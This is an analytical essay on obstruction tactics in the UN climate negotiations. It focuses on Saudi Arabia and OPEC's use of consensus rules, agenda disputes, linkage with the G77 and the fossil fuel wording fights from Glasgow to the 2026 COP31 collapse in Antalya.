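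The chair can propose to limit speaking time or close a debate, but cannot impose either. In most international bodies, a majority would settle such a motion. Rule 42 was supposed to specify that majority for the climate talks, but countries never adopted it, so even a motion to end a debate requires consensus, according to the UNFCCC guide. A delegation that wants to keep talking can therefore block the motion by objecting.

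Under Rule 16, any item left unfinished at the end of a session automatically goes on the agenda of the next regular session, unless the parties decide otherwise. This protects minorities, because a majority cannot get rid of an awkward subject by stalling until the conference closes. The rule has helped keep response measures on the agenda. But it also helps states that want to block a proposal. They can keep negotiators from agreeing on anything by the last evening, which spares them from having to defeat the proposal openly and possibly explain themselves in public. Negotiators then try again six months or a year later, often without an agreed draft to start from.

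### Disputing the agenda

*Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (De Pryck, Viola and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes procedural obstruction, which slows or derails the negotiations, from obstruction of their substance, such as manipulating how negotiators define an issue. *Climate Obstruction in the UNFCCC* (Climate Social Science Network, 2025) lists 14 tactics and the stages of a negotiation at which they tend to appear, and several of them work best on the first day.

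Each session begins with the adoption of its agenda, which also requires consensus. Any party can propose an item or object to one. The chair usually sets a disputed item aside, consults on it privately, and lets the rest of the work begin. This approach failed in June 2013, when Russia, still angry about Doha, insisted on a new item about how the parties take decisions. The dispute paralysed the Subsidiary Body for Implementation for the entire session.

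Saudi Arabia raised the same kind of objection at COP26 in Glasgow in 2021. Its delegates argued that the parties could not discuss the British presidency's cover decision because it was not on the agenda. Their objection had some basis, since a cover decision is a presidency's attempt to draw the conference's work together and need not match any agenda item. The parties negotiated and adopted it anyway.

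Delegates can also add to the agenda. Saudi Arabia and its Arab allies have tried to get response measures discussed under as many items as possible. Depledge and colleagues cite a count of agenda items since 1995 in which response measures were the fourth most discussed substantive issue, ahead of adaptation, technology and science. Few governments outside the exporting countries would rank the subject so high.

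### Insisting on equal progress in every room

Delegates at a COP negotiate different items in separate rooms, and those in one room can refuse to proceed until talks in another catch up. Saudi negotiators call for "parallel progress", a form of issue linkage. They have often used it to delay an item they dislike until they get something on response measures, and they have linked adaptation aid to their own concerns in a similar way.

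The tactic can work within a single paragraph. In March 2023, governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of the IPCC's latest assessment. The authors wanted to mention the barriers to removing carbon dioxide from the air, a technology that would let countries burn more oil. The Saudi delegate replied that if they did, her country would require similar language on the feasibility of solar power and other renewables.

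Demanding balance is ordinary bargaining, and the EU did something similar in Belém when it made its offer on adaptation finance conditional on emission cuts. The exporters can do more damage with this tactic because they lose little when talks stall. A small island state that held up talks on emissions to get more adaptation money would be delaying emission cuts it needs.

### Objecting late

An objection is more effective near the end of a conference, when the parties have traded concessions across many subjects and nobody has time to reopen them. At the last preparatory meeting before Berlin, in February 1995, OPEC suddenly proposed reserving a seat for fossil fuel economies on the bureau, the committee that helps run the COP. Small island states already had a reserved seat because of their vulnerability. OPEC did not get the reserved seat, but the parties informally agreed that one of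 the ordinary regional seats would always go to a fossil fuel economy.

The best-known late objection came from coal users at the Glasgow conference in November 2021. In the closing hours, China, India and South Africa, among others, objected to a call for the "phaseout" of coal power. After hurried talks on the plenary floor, negotiators changed the wording to "phase down". Switzerland and others protested but accepted the change because rejecting it would have put the whole package at risk.

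### Contesting scientific reports

The IPCC's reports matter in the talks because states cite them when they ask for deeper emission cuts. Saudi Arabia has disputed the reports both when governments approve the summaries line by line and when the parties to the convention decide how to respond.

In Madrid in November 1995, Saudi delegates tried to block the finding in the IPCC's second assessment that people were already having a discernible influence on the climate, but the finding survived. *Oil kingdom and a 'high priest' stall action for 30 years* (Chemnick 2018) describes a quarrel there between a diplomat and Benjamin Santer, an American climate researcher and a lead author of the report. The following year, the parties considered calling the report a basis for "urgent action". The exasperated chair asked for a show of hands, and more than 100 countries supported the paragraph while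 11, most of them OPEC members, opposed it. The parties dropped the paragraph, although it would have passed easily under a two-thirds rule.

In 2015, the parties asked the IPCC to compare warming of 1.5°C with warming of 2°C. The resulting report made a strong case for much faster emission cuts. At COP24, in Katowice in December 2018, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States would only agree to "note" it. Ayman Shasly, a former Saudi chief negotiator, later told Carbon Brief that welcoming it would be "giving legitimacy to some scientific report".

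The committee on science could not agree, so the item went to its next session under rule 16. The COP later avoided the dispute by welcoming only the report's "timely completion" in its main decision, and not its contents. The report's findings were unchanged, but states that wanted to base new commitments on them had no COP endorsement to quote.

Saudi delegates were also among the most active when governments approved the IPCC's sixth assessment between 2021 and 2023. Depledge and colleagues counted their recorded interventions in the four approval sessions:

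| Report | Subject | Saudi interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Working Group I | Physical science | 97 |
| Working Group II | Impacts and adaptation | 69 |
| Working Group III | Cutting emissions | 145 |
| Synthesis report | All of the above | 79 |

The high total of 390 interventions does not prove obstruction, because India, China and the United States also spoke a great deal, and a delegation with good experts and a lot at stake will naturally speak often. The content of the interventions is better evidence. Saudi delegates had every reference to fossil fuel emissions removed from the summary on physical science, arguing that this working group should consider emissions and leave their sources to others. They also secured a mention of the "adverse distributional impacts" of removing fuel subsidies. The addition is defensible because poor households suffer when fuel prices rise suddenly, but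 the deletion is much harder to defend because a reader of the summary would want to know where the carbon dioxide comes from.

### Editing the text

All negotiators normally receive a new draft at the same time, as a file they cannot edit, so that nobody has an advantage. At COP29 in Baku in November 2024, the Azerbaijani presidency circulated a document on the just transition programme after consulting Saudi Arabia. The Guardian reported that the file contained tracked changes and that a Saudi energy ministry official had made some of them. One change deleted a passage that encouraged countries to align their just transition plans with the outcome of the first global stocktake, the Dubai decision that called for a move away from fossil fuels.

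The presidency was at least as much at fault as the Saudi official, because it should have kept control of the file. The edit had no legal force, since any other party could ask for the passage to be restored. But whoever edits a draft first has an advantage, because the others must then spend time arguing to restore what was cut. The parties did not agree on the just transition text in Baku and resumed work on it the following June.

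### Running out the clock in small groups

When a plenary can't agree on a paragraph, the chair usually sends it to a smaller drafting group. This is often sensible, because twenty people can agree on a sentence more easily than two thousand. But a determined delegation can also use up time in the smaller group. If that group fails to agree, the paragraph returns to the plenary still disputed, with fewer hours left to settle it.

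The IPCC's approval session for the 1.5°C report, held in South Korea in October 2018, shows how two countries can hold up a decision. One paragraph of the report's summary compared countries' climate plans with what the 1.5°C limit would require. Saudi Arabia and Egypt objected that the plans were outside the report's agreed outline. The chairs sent the paragraph to a contact group, where they were the only dissenters. The authors offered new wording that didn't name the plans, but the two countries rejected that too, because readers would still know it meant the plans. After hours of deadlock, they let the summary through with their opposition on record, and the paragraph referred vaguely to "nationally stated mitigation ambition".

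Long speeches have a similar effect. In Dubai in 2023, Saudi delegates spoke for so long that they used up nearly all the time for some meetings on fossil fuels, according to *Saudi Arabia is a ‘wrecking ball’ in global climate talks*, a New York Times report reprinted by The Business Standard. They also proposed wording they could expect other countries to reject.

These methods favour large delegations. De Pryck and colleagues note that poorer countries struggle to attend parallel meetings, have fewer lawyers and scientists, and lose the most when talks continue into the night. A delegation of four may have nobody left in the room when the text changes at two in the morning, while one with dozens of specialists can send a fresh negotiator.

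### How to tell an obstructer from a hard bargainer

Most delegations use some of these tactics at times. In *Striving for No*, Depledge (2008) asked how to tell a state that wants a better deal from one that wants no deal. Depledge, who had worked for the UN climate secretariat, argued that some delegations take part to prevent an agreement, although researchers on international negotiations often assume that everyone at the table wants one.

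A hard bargainer and an obstructer have different aims. A hard bargainer will sign once the others have made the concessions it wants. An obstructer prefers failure to any agreement it is likely to be offered, so concessions only give it something new to argue about. Observers cannot see a government's aims, so Depledge looked at conduct. She used the term systematic obstructionism for a sustained and aggressive use of blocking tactics, "applied not just on one or two issues" but to the negotiations as a whole. France would not meet this definition if it blocked a text on farm subsidies once, because it supports most of the rest of the process.

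Saudi Arabia's record up to 2008 fits the description well. It opposed a voting rule before the first COP in Berlin began, and it disputed the IPCC's findings in 1995 and 1996. When the parties considered the third assessment in Marrakesh in 2001, Saudi Arabia and its OPEC allies had the word "implications" removed from the decision and references to scientific uncertainties and response measures added. Saudi Arabia also joined the convention as late as it could while still being able to take part in Berlin. If it simply disliked the treaty, it could have stayed out, but then it would have had no vote and no right to object.

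Depledge ended by asking whether Saudi Arabia might be moving beyond obstruction. The kingdom had given some reason to think so when it joined the Kyoto Protocol in January 2005, and when King Abdullah pledged $300 million for research on energy and climate change in November 2007. Al-Sarihi later argued more firmly, in *Saudi Arabia and Climate Change*, that the country had moved "from systematic obstructionism to conditional acceptance". By then Saudi Arabia had offered to reduce its annual emissions by up to 130 million tonnes by 2030, on conditions that protected its oil exports.

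### Later tests of the diagnosis

Morten Flisnes of CICERO, a climate research institute in Oslo, counted 45 acts of obstruction by Saudi Arabia from 2012 to 2018, when the parties negotiated the Paris Agreement and its detailed rules. He based his study, published in 2019, on the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, IISD's daily record of the talks. In most of these acts, the delegation held back progress on items it cared less about to gain leverage elsewhere, postponed decisions, raised procedural objections or repeated its demands in several rooms.

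| Study | Period | Main evidence | View of Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depledge (2008) | 1990s to 2008 | Negotiating record and tactics | An obstructer that may be changing |
| Flisnes (2019) | 2012 to 2018 | 45 acts in open meetings | Still obstructing |
| Depledge and colleagues (2023) | 1990s to 2023 | Case histories and IPCC interventions | The most consistent obstructer |
| De Pryck and colleagues (2025) | 1990s to 2023 | Review of research | One of many states that obstruct |

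Flisnes's count of 45 acts in seven years is evidence against a clean break after 2008, but it is hard to interpret alone because he did not provide the same count for India, the United States or the EU. The true number is certainly higher, since the bulletin's reporters cannot enter closed meetings and the count leaves out what Saudi Arabia did through its coalitions. Flisnes also pointed out that the acts differ greatly in weight, from repeating a demand, which wastes an hour, to refusing to negotiate, which can end work on an item for a year. "Conditional acceptance" could be true as well, because a government can accept the Paris Agreement and still obstruct what the parties try to build on it.

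Depledge and colleagues are much less tentative than Depledge was in 2008. They say the Saudi delegation has asked first for compensation, then for help with diversification, and then for carbon capture and hydrogen, all for the same purpose. Their paper is also advocacy, published just before the Dubai conference and ending with a call for Saudi Arabia to stop obstructing the talks. Its examples are well documented, but a fair test would also need cases where Saudi Arabia made concessions, and the paper includes very few.

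De Pryck and colleagues conclude that most major emitters, not only Saudi Arabia, have held positions that could qualify as obstructive. They cite researchers who consider the United States the country that has done most to undermine climate action. Their definition of obstruction is wider than Depledge's and covers efforts by powerful interests to slow or block climate policy. It therefore includes the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, even though the United States had helped to negotiate it.

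Depledge and colleagues also list the winners of the Fossil of the Day. The Climate Action Network, a coalition of campaign groups, gives this mock award to unhelpful countries at each COP. Between 2015 and 2023, Saudi Arabia won it at four conferences, fewer than the United States, and never won the main prize. This is poor evidence that Saudi Arabia behaved better, because the campaigners prefer to target governments that care about their reputation, and Depledge and colleagues think the Saudi delegation does not.

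The four studies are less independent than they look, because Joanna Depledge wrote or co-wrote two of them, Kari De Pryck co-wrote two, and much of the evidence comes from the same bulletin. Their accounts of what Saudi delegates did match, and few people dispute them. But Saudi officials have their own account of whether those delegates were trying to prevent an agreement.

### The Saudi reply

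Saudi officials say they are defending what the parties agreed. Under Article 3.3 of the convention, climate policy should "cover all relevant sources, sinks and reservoirs" of greenhouse gases and all economic sectors. The officials interpret the convention as a promise to deal with emissions that lets each country decide how. They argue that singling out oil and gas in a decision would turn a climate treaty into an energy treaty. A Saudi delegate told the plenary in Baku that the Arab Group would not accept any text naming oil and gas, and the group repeated this position in Belém a year later.

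This position is old. Luomi (2009), in *Bargaining in the Saudi bazaar*, found that complaints of "discrimination" against carbon dioxide and fossil fuels recurred in Saudi statements, and that preserving oil revenue was a pillar of the country's policy. The position leads to the argument that, if the aim is to keep carbon dioxide out of the air, a country that uses carbon capture should get as much credit as one that builds wind farms.

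The Saudi delegation also presents itself as a defender of developing countries. It objects when meetings run late or overlap and when translations are missing, which all cause real trouble for small delegations. It can also argue that poorer countries are right to insist on exact procedure and distrust improvised texts, because rich countries did not keep their promise to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020.

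The legal argument in this reply is weaker than it sounds. Article 3.3 requires climate policy as a whole to be comprehensive, but a single decision can still address a single source. The parties have a programme devoted to forests, which Saudi Arabia accepted. The long speeches in Dubai also weaken the argument about small delegations. The argument about technology is the strongest of the three, at least for industries such as cement, but it is much weaker for oil burned in cars.

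### What evidence would separate the two readings

Most Saudi conduct could be either hard bargaining or obstruction, because both involve objecting, delaying and demanding concessions. Cases in which a hard bargainer and an obstructer would act differently are better evidence of which account is right.

Saudi Arabia's response to the Dubai decision of 2023 is evidence of whether it was bargaining hard or obstructing. The paragraph that called for a transition away from fossil fuels also endorsed carbon capture, Saudi Arabia's preferred technology. A hard bargainer that had gained from a deal should have been willing to repeat it, but in Baku a year later Saudi Arabia resisted any reference to the fossil fuel part. This supports the charge of obstruction and is hard to reconcile with the government's claim that it defends agreed text. Saudi officials could answer that the paragraph was a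 list of options and that other states were quoting only one of them. Their critics could test that answer by proposing the whole paragraph again, word for word. If Saudi Arabia refused, the answer would be hard to believe.

Another good test would be whether Saudi delegates complain about procedure consistently. Depledge and colleagues report that longtime observers see the Saudi objections as opportunistic, but they do not show how often Saudi delegates kept quiet about a late meeting or an untranslated document when the result suited them. A researcher could record every breach of procedure in the bulletin's reports and compare how often the Saudis objected when the text on the table helped oil exporters with how often they objected when it hurt them. A delegation that cared about fairness would object about equally often in both cases. The researcher would also have to count other countries'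 objections to know what is normal.

Saudi Arabia's conduct outside the climate convention helps to test the claim about agreed text. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *COP30 and Beyond*, Saudi Arabia pushed aggressively in 2025 to keep mention of the energy transition out of at least five global negotiations. It also joined Russia in blocking a World Health Organization vote on an action plan for climate change and health. Article 3.3 of the climate convention cannot explain this conduct, because those bodies work under other treaties. A general objection to singling out oil could explain it, as could a wish to protect oil sales. Only the Saudi energy ministry's instructions to its negotiators would show whether they may agree to a text on fossil fuels in return for concessions, and which ones.

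## Tying the claims of oil exporters to the needs of poorer countries

A COP president can overrule one stubborn delegation more easily than a bloc of developing countries, so the oil exporters needed allies. They found them in the G77 and China group, although many of its members import oil and would suffer badly in a warmer climate. The exporters used this alliance to tie their claims to the poorer members' need for money to adapt to climate change.

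### How the link works

The link begins in Article 4.8 of the convention, where a single sentence covers both countries harmed by climate change and countries harmed by climate policy. Barnett and Dessai (2002), in *Articles 4.8 and 4.9 of the UNFCCC*, noted that the small island states in AOSIS took this article and Kyoto's Article 3.14 to mean help to build their capacity to adapt. But OPEC's members could cite the same articles to demand the same attention as the islands.

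Suppose an island state wants $50 million for sea walls and an oil exporter wants the same amount to build new industries. Both cite Article 4.8, so the parties discuss the requests under one agenda item and negotiate one draft decision. The industrialised countries would pay for the sea walls but not for the industries. If the requests were separate, they could approve one and reject the other. With a joint draft, the exporter can withhold its consent to the paragraph on sea walls until the industrialised countries accept the paragraph on industries. If they refuse, time runs out and the whole item moves to the next session.

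The island has then lost six months or a year, while the exporter is no worse off. If the donors give in, the exporter gains money or a new discussion of response measures. The islands also have a reason to press the donors to give in, because that is the quickest way to get their own money.

### What the exporters held up

Dessai (2004) looked for this pattern in *An Analysis of the Role of OPEC as a G77 Member*, a study for the environmental organisation WWF. He interviewed ten people between June and November 2004, most of them G77 delegates, including two from OPEC countries. They told him that Saudi Arabia constantly demanded "equal progress", usually by naming an issue on which it knew the other side would not move.

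Decision 5/CP.7, which the parties adopted in Marrakesh in 2001, dealt with adaptation, the needs of the least developed countries and response measures in separate parts of one document. The parties failed to agree on how to carry it out at the Milan COP in December 2003 and again in Bonn in June 2004. Dessai attributes the failure to OPEC's stance and concludes that it delayed possible help with adaptation and insurance.

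The Special Climate Change Fund, which was supposed to pay for both adaptation and economic diversification, ran into similar trouble. In Milan the EU refused to finance diversification in oil-exporting countries, arguing that some member states' laws prohibited it. The G77, with Nigeria as its coordinator on the issue, accused the EU of going back on the Marrakesh deal, and China and Argentina supported the complaint. On the last day the parties made adaptation the fund's top priority and postponed the question of diversification for a year.

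The EU shares the blame for this delay because it had accepted diversification as one of the fund's purposes two years earlier. A poor country could reasonably back OPEC on this issue without caring about oil, since donors that reopened one promise might reopen others.

The least developed countries did better in Marrakesh, where they obtained their own fund and expert group, largely separate from the dispute over response measures. But small island states such as Barbados and Fiji were not on the UN's list of least developed countries and could not use that fund, so the delay to the Special Climate Change Fund mattered more to them.

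In *The Worst of Friends*, Barnett (2008) concluded that unity with OPEC delayed adaptation aid to most developing countries, risked weaker emission cuts after 2012, and kept them dependent on increasingly expensive imported oil.

None of this evidence shows how much money poorer countries lost. Dessai documents stalled decisions, but a faster decision might not have produced much more aid, because donors later put little into the Special Climate Change Fund. Barnett and Dessai also worked together, so their studies are not three independent findings.

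### Who spoke for the group

The G77's chair changes every year and speaks for all its members. OPEC countries held the post in five of the seven years from 1998 to 2004: Indonesia, Nigeria, Iran, Venezuela and Qatar. Most of Dessai's interviewees said this was partly because the chair has to bear the costs of the job, which OPEC countries could better afford. One delegate added that the larger developing countries could influence the group without chairing it, while OPEC's members might have felt isolated without the post.

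The G77 did much of its work in smaller teams that prepared its position on each subject. In the talks that led to Kyoto, OPEC countries supplied 4 of the 17 members of the G77 team on climate policies, and two of them, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela, coordinated it. Dessai's interviewees complained that OPEC coordinators sometimes drafted text without consulting the others, or spoke for the G77 without a mandate. At times the Saudis did not turn up, which left the group with no position. Other members reprimanded OPEC delegates for speaking out of turn, but with little effect.

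OPEC could not always control the G77. In Berlin in 1995, India led a "Green Group" of non-OPEC developing countries that joined the EU in supporting negotiations on binding targets for industrialised countries. The following year, in Geneva, the majority pushed through a ministerial declaration over OPEC's objections. According to Dessai, OPEC's members then concentrated on winning support inside the G77.

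In 1997 the G77 included the oil exporters' proposed compensation fund in its joint position to secure OPEC's endorsement, but most members did little to defend the fund in Kyoto. OPEC then argued that the group had offered the fund as a package with the clean development mechanism, which let industrialised countries earn emission credits by paying for projects in developing countries. The other members accepted the mechanism without the fund.

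These cases suggest that OPEC could delay an issue mainly when an existing text linked it to response measures. Decision 5/CP.7 and the Special Climate Change Fund both made that link. The clean development mechanism and the fund for the least developed countries had largely separate texts and went ahead.

### Why the poorer countries stayed

Kasa, Gullberg and Heggelund (2007), in *The Group of 77 in the international climate negotiations*, described much of the G77 as an "insecure alliance between the unwilling", meaning OPEC, and the powerless, meaning the least developed countries. They thought poverty alone could not explain why such different countries stayed together. Many of these states are also politically weak and rely on the UN for aid and for respect for their sovereignty. A small African state has little influence over the EU by itself, but much more as one of 130 countries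 with a common position. Barnett likewise attributes OPEC's influence to the other members' wish to preserve that unity.

OPEC's members also brought a large team of experienced lawyers and negotiators, which the others lacked, and helped the small delegations of the poorest countries. Those delegations had good reason to welcome help from people who knew the rules and had a draft ready, but this help also gave Saudi Arabia a chance to shape the draft.

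Aid created some goodwill as well. The OPEC Fund for International Development, which OPEC's members set up in 1976, had provided about $7.1 billion to other developing countries by July 2004. One OPEC delegate told Dessai that the fund was among the reasons the G77 thought well of OPEC. But most of the other G77 delegates he interviewed described OPEC's role as obstructive, and one had lost all faith in Saudi Arabia. Dessai does not show that any government received money for its support in the climate talks.

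The members also agreed that the industrialised countries had caused most of the warming and should act first, and they did not want emission targets of their own. This mattered greatly to China, which feared that others would single it out as its economy and emissions grew. According to Dessai, China, India and Brazil let OPEC do as it liked on subjects that did not concern them.

Small island states would have gained little by leaving the G77. They could already speak for themselves through the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), which had proposed by the Berlin COP that industrialised countries cut carbon dioxide emissions to at least 20 percent below 1990 levels by 2005. If they had left, they would have lost the G77's support on finance, and Saudi Arabia would still have had its seat and its power to object.

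### How the carbon border charge widened the alliance

For two decades after 1992, major oil exporters were the main force behind the response measures agenda, according to *Climate Negotiations on Response Measures*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI. Larger economies now have their own complaint, about the EU's carbon border charge. Since January 2026, EU importers have owed this charge on the carbon dioxide that foreign producers emit when they make steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser and a few other goods.

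Suppose an Indian mill emits 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, and an EU emission permit costs €80. In 2034, when the charge reaches its full level under the schedule the EU adopted in 2023, the importer would owe €200 per tonne of steel, less any carbon price the mill had already paid in India. The mill would have to lower its price, emit less or lose customers.

A European mill with the same emissions would also pay €200, so the EU considers the charge fair. It also fears that without the charge, steelmaking would move to countries with no carbon price. The Indian government objects that the climate treaties expect less of poorer countries, while the charge makes their exporters pay Europe's carbon price and sends the money to Europe.

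Such objections predate the charge. According to *What Should Be Included in the Definition of a Climate Response Measure?*, another CIGI paper, supporters of a draft paragraph against unilateral trade measures included China, India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Sudan, and its opponents included the United States and the EU. The parties dropped the paragraph. Saudi Arabia had also submitted a paper to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2002 about the harm that rich countries' energy taxes and subsidies did to oil exporters.

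The parties have also disagreed for years about whether trade complaints belong in the UNFCCC or the WTO. *Climate Negotiations on Response Measures* quotes the researcher Nicholas Chan, who calls this a "dichotomous deadlock" that has left little attention for ways the two bodies could divide the work. A government that objects to the border charge has a good reason to prefer the UNFCCC, because that treaty includes the principle that rich countries should do more.

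But the parties had never formally made trade a separate subject under the convention or the Paris Agreement, according to C2ES's *Considerations For the First Climate and Trade Dialogue*. Opponents of the border charge therefore had reason to keep the response measures forum going, whatever they thought about oil. In 2024 the Katowice committee's new work plan referred to "cross-border impacts" for the first time. Govindasamy (2025), in *Bridging Climate Action and Trade Through Multilateralism*, describes how Brazil, South Africa, India and China revived the issue as a group.

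In Belém in November 2025, oil exporters and their allies obtained dialogues on trade, with sessions in June of 2026, 2027 and 2028. India, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, said it was glad that "there's a space at least now to discuss trade and climate linkages" (Chatterjee and Raman, 2025, *COP30 ends with delicate Belém Political Package amid last-minute drama*). The G77's spokesman in Belém was from Iraq, a founding member of OPEC.

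The governments repeated their positions at the first dialogue, in Bonn in June 2026. Isha Sharma and Aman Srivastava wrote in an opinion article for The Quint, an Indian news site, that developing countries called the burden of such trade measures inequitable, while developed countries defended them as a legitimate way to deal with the cost of emissions. In Antalya that November, trade measures were among the unresolved disputes in the just transition talks after the first week, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth.

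### Whose interests the alliance serves

Barnett argues that OPEC's interests diverge from those of most of the G77, and that the alliance harms the other members. Third World Network argues that climate-related trade measures tend to do the most harm in the poorest parts of developing economies, which would give the whole G77 a reason to oppose them. A comparison of the likely effects on three members shows that each view is right about some policies.

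| Policy in importing countries | Saudi Arabia | India | Maldives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher petrol taxes | Loses oil income | Pays less for imported oil | Pays less for imported oil |
| Carbon border charge | Loses some sales of aluminium and fertiliser | Loses some sales of steel and aluminium | Almost no effect |
| Tax on jet fuel | Loses oil income | Small, mixed effects | Loses tourists |

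Barnett is clearly right about petrol taxes, which caused the original complaint, because most of the G77 gains from cheaper oil. India and Saudi Arabia do share an interest in opposing the border charge, though it is a much larger issue for India. The Maldives has little at stake in the charge, but it has its own reason to want a forum on response measures, because most of its visitors arrive by air.

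Even OPEC's members did not all share the Saudi interest. Dessai found that of the four OPEC members that had submitted national climate reports, only Iran mentioned response measures. Agriculture made up about 17 percent of Indonesia's GDP in 2003 and oil exports less than 5 percent, so damage to farming could easily have cost the country more than a fall in oil demand.

The old link to adaptation money also looks weaker now. In Belém the least developed countries asked donors to triple adaptation finance by 2030, in grants, but got only a call to do so by 2035. India blamed developed countries for the delay. In Bonn, developing countries wanted to include the tripling in the global goal on adaptation, and developed countries refused. Sharma and Srivastava explain that the donors feared others would blame their failure to pay for a lack of progress on adaptation. None of these accounts attributes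 the shortfall to OPEC.

Chatterjee and Kung report that the parties in Antalya adopted decisions on the global goal on adaptation, national adaptation plans and the Adaptation Fund, even though they could not agree on the response measures forum. If the exporters had insisted strictly on "equal progress", they would have blocked those decisions too. They may have chosen not to because holding up adaptation would have angered allies they needed on fossil fuels and trade. Separate agenda items also made a blockade harder to justify than in 2003.

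The EU could weaken the alliance by exempting the least developed countries from the border charge or returning the revenue to them. If they then lost interest in the response measures agenda, trade had probably kept them in the coalition on that issue. If they continued to support it, the more likely reason would be loyalty to the G77 or the wish for a united front on finance. India would still object, because its steelmakers would still pay the charge.

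## What obstruction has achieved and what has been tried against it

In three decades of climate talks, oil exporters have obtained no compensation for lost sales. They have done much better at keeping fossil fuels out of COP decisions. The parties mentioned fossil fuels in the 1992 convention mainly out of concern for economies that depend on them, and did not agree on a COP decision to use less of any fossil fuel until 2021.

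### Fossil fuel wording from Glasgow to Belém

These decisions do not oblige any country to burn less oil, but governments cite them when they set national targets, and campaigners cite them in court. The table compares the strongest wording that states asked for with the wording the parties agreed on.

| Conference | Strongest widely supported demand | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, 2021 (COP26) | Phase out coal power | "Phasedown" of coal power without carbon capture |
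| Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 (COP27) | Phase down all fossil fuels | The Glasgow wording again |
| Dubai, 2023 (COP28) | Phase out all fossil fuels | "Transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" |
| Baku, 2024 (COP29) | Repeat the Dubai wording | No repetition of it |
| Belém, 2025 (COP30) | A roadmap for the transition | No mention of fossil fuels |
| Antalya, 2026 (COP31) | Name the transition | No cover decision |

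The exporters gave up the most in Dubai. Haitham Al Ghais, OPEC's secretary general, urged member governments during the conference to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels. A week later they accepted one that included concessions to them. Its call to move away from fossil fuels covers only energy systems, which leaves out plastics and other industrial uses of oil. The same paragraph endorses carbon capture, and a later one gives a role to "transitional fuels", which most delegates took to mean natural gas. The host, the United Arab Emirates, was an OPEC member that wanted its conference to succeed. The United States and China had also agreed beforehand on language about replacing fossil fuels with renewables.

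After Dubai, the states that wanted stronger wording spent their effort defending what they had won. In Belém more than 80 countries asked for a roadmap, but the final document "avoided any firm commitment to exiting fossil fuels", according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 in Türkiye seen as opportunity to revive climate action*. The Brazilian presidency promised to write a voluntary roadmap on its own authority.

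### The last days in Antalya

COP31 opened on 9 November 2026. Turkey held the presidency and Australia led the negotiations, a compromise after both had wanted to host. Divisions deepened when the presidency released a revised draft of the cover decision, the Antalya pact, that did not mention fossil fuels, according to MarineLink's *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse* (2026), a republished Reuters report based on interviews with negotiators.

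The parties also disagreed about much else. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft of 16 November, referred to the Like-Minded Developing Countries' call in Belém for developed countries to reach net zero emissions by 2030, which no European government was likely to accept.

Saudi Arabia maintained through the second week that the text must not mention fossil fuels and should promote carbon capture. An Asian delegate told Reuters that the Saudis presented these points as non-negotiable, even existential.

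The drafts contained a global aspiration to reach "gigatonne scale" carbon capture by 2035. *The COP We Need #7* (Goodfellow, 2026), a post by a blogger who campaigns for voting reform, cites a Third World Network report that Saudi Arabia had proposed the figure. A gigatonne is a billion tonnes, and the world's capture plants can now handle well under a tenth of that in a year. Capture on that scale would allow more oil use under a fixed limit on emissions.

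The EU also hardened its position. On Saturday 21 November, a day after the conference was due to end, its climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said the result would be a good deal or no deal. Germany had brought together small island states and other members of the High Ambition Coalition, a group of vulnerable and developed countries that favours faster emission cuts. In a letter to the presidency, they insisted that any deal must mention the transition away from fossil fuels. Reuters reported that around 130 countries backed the letter.

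Chatterjee and Kung dispute that number. Their sources said that more than 100 developing countries, including the Like-Minded Developing Countries, the Arab Group and the African Group, did not support the request. The convention has 198 parties, so if both counts are right, at least 30 countries were on both sides. Some governments may have backed the letter while their group's spokesman opposed it. The two reports may also concern different requests, because Reuters describes a demand to mention the transition, while Chatterjee and Kung describe a demand to include the roadmap. A government could accept the first and reject the second.

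The final text, released early on Sunday, kept the gigatonne target and did not name fossil fuels. Its preamble recalled the whole Dubai decision, which does name them. According to Darragh O'Brien, the Irish minister who spoke for the EU, the bloc had proposed weaker language near the end, merely acknowledging that some countries were already moving away from fossil fuels, but the presidencies refused.

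*The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) lists Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu, Belize, the EU, the UK and Norway as the states that rejected the pact. Murat Kurum, the Turkish president of the COP, told the closing plenary that he saw no agreement and would not put forward another text. No COP had ended without a political agreement since Copenhagen in 2009.

Restoring the words on fossil fuels might not have saved the pact. The Marshall Islands also objected to the pact's support for carbon capture and its weak response to warming beyond 1.5°C. Panama had announced in a letter that it would object to any decision that did not reform how the parties make decisions, and Saudi Arabia was very unlikely to agree to such a reform.

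### Two accounts of the failure

Negotiators from Europe, Latin America, Asia, Africa and the small islands told Reuters that Saudi resistance was the main reason for the failure. They also complained that Saudi officials had regular access to the presidency while other delegations struggled to get meetings. O'Brien told AFP that oil states had taken the conference hostage, according to The Brussels Times' *COP31 has been 'held hostage by oil-producing nations,' says EU presidency* (2026). The Turkish presidency denied giving anyone preferential treatment.

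Al Ghais answered that the oil producers had negotiated in good faith and "were not the Parties that walked out", according to Reuters' *OPEC blames EU for COP31 collapse* (2026). He said they had been willing to accept the final text, including its reference to the Dubai decision, and accused the EU of hypocrisy for postponing methane rules for oil and gas importers until 2029. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported his further point that the EU's imports of liquefied natural gas had nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025. Kurum partly agreed, blaming the EU's focus on the "definition of fossil fuels" as well as disputes about climate finance.

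Chatterjee and Kung also blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition. In their account, many developing countries would have adopted the pact despite its weak language on finance and trade. Several developing-country groups complained that nobody had consulted them since 19 November, and some delegates suspected the presidency was talking only to developed countries.

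The two accounts agree that the EU and its allies would accept only a text that named fossil fuels, and that Saudi Arabia would reject any such text. Because decisions required consensus, either side could veto the other's text. The EU's veto was the visible one because the presidency's final offer happened to suit the exporters. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, described the deadlock in much the same way.

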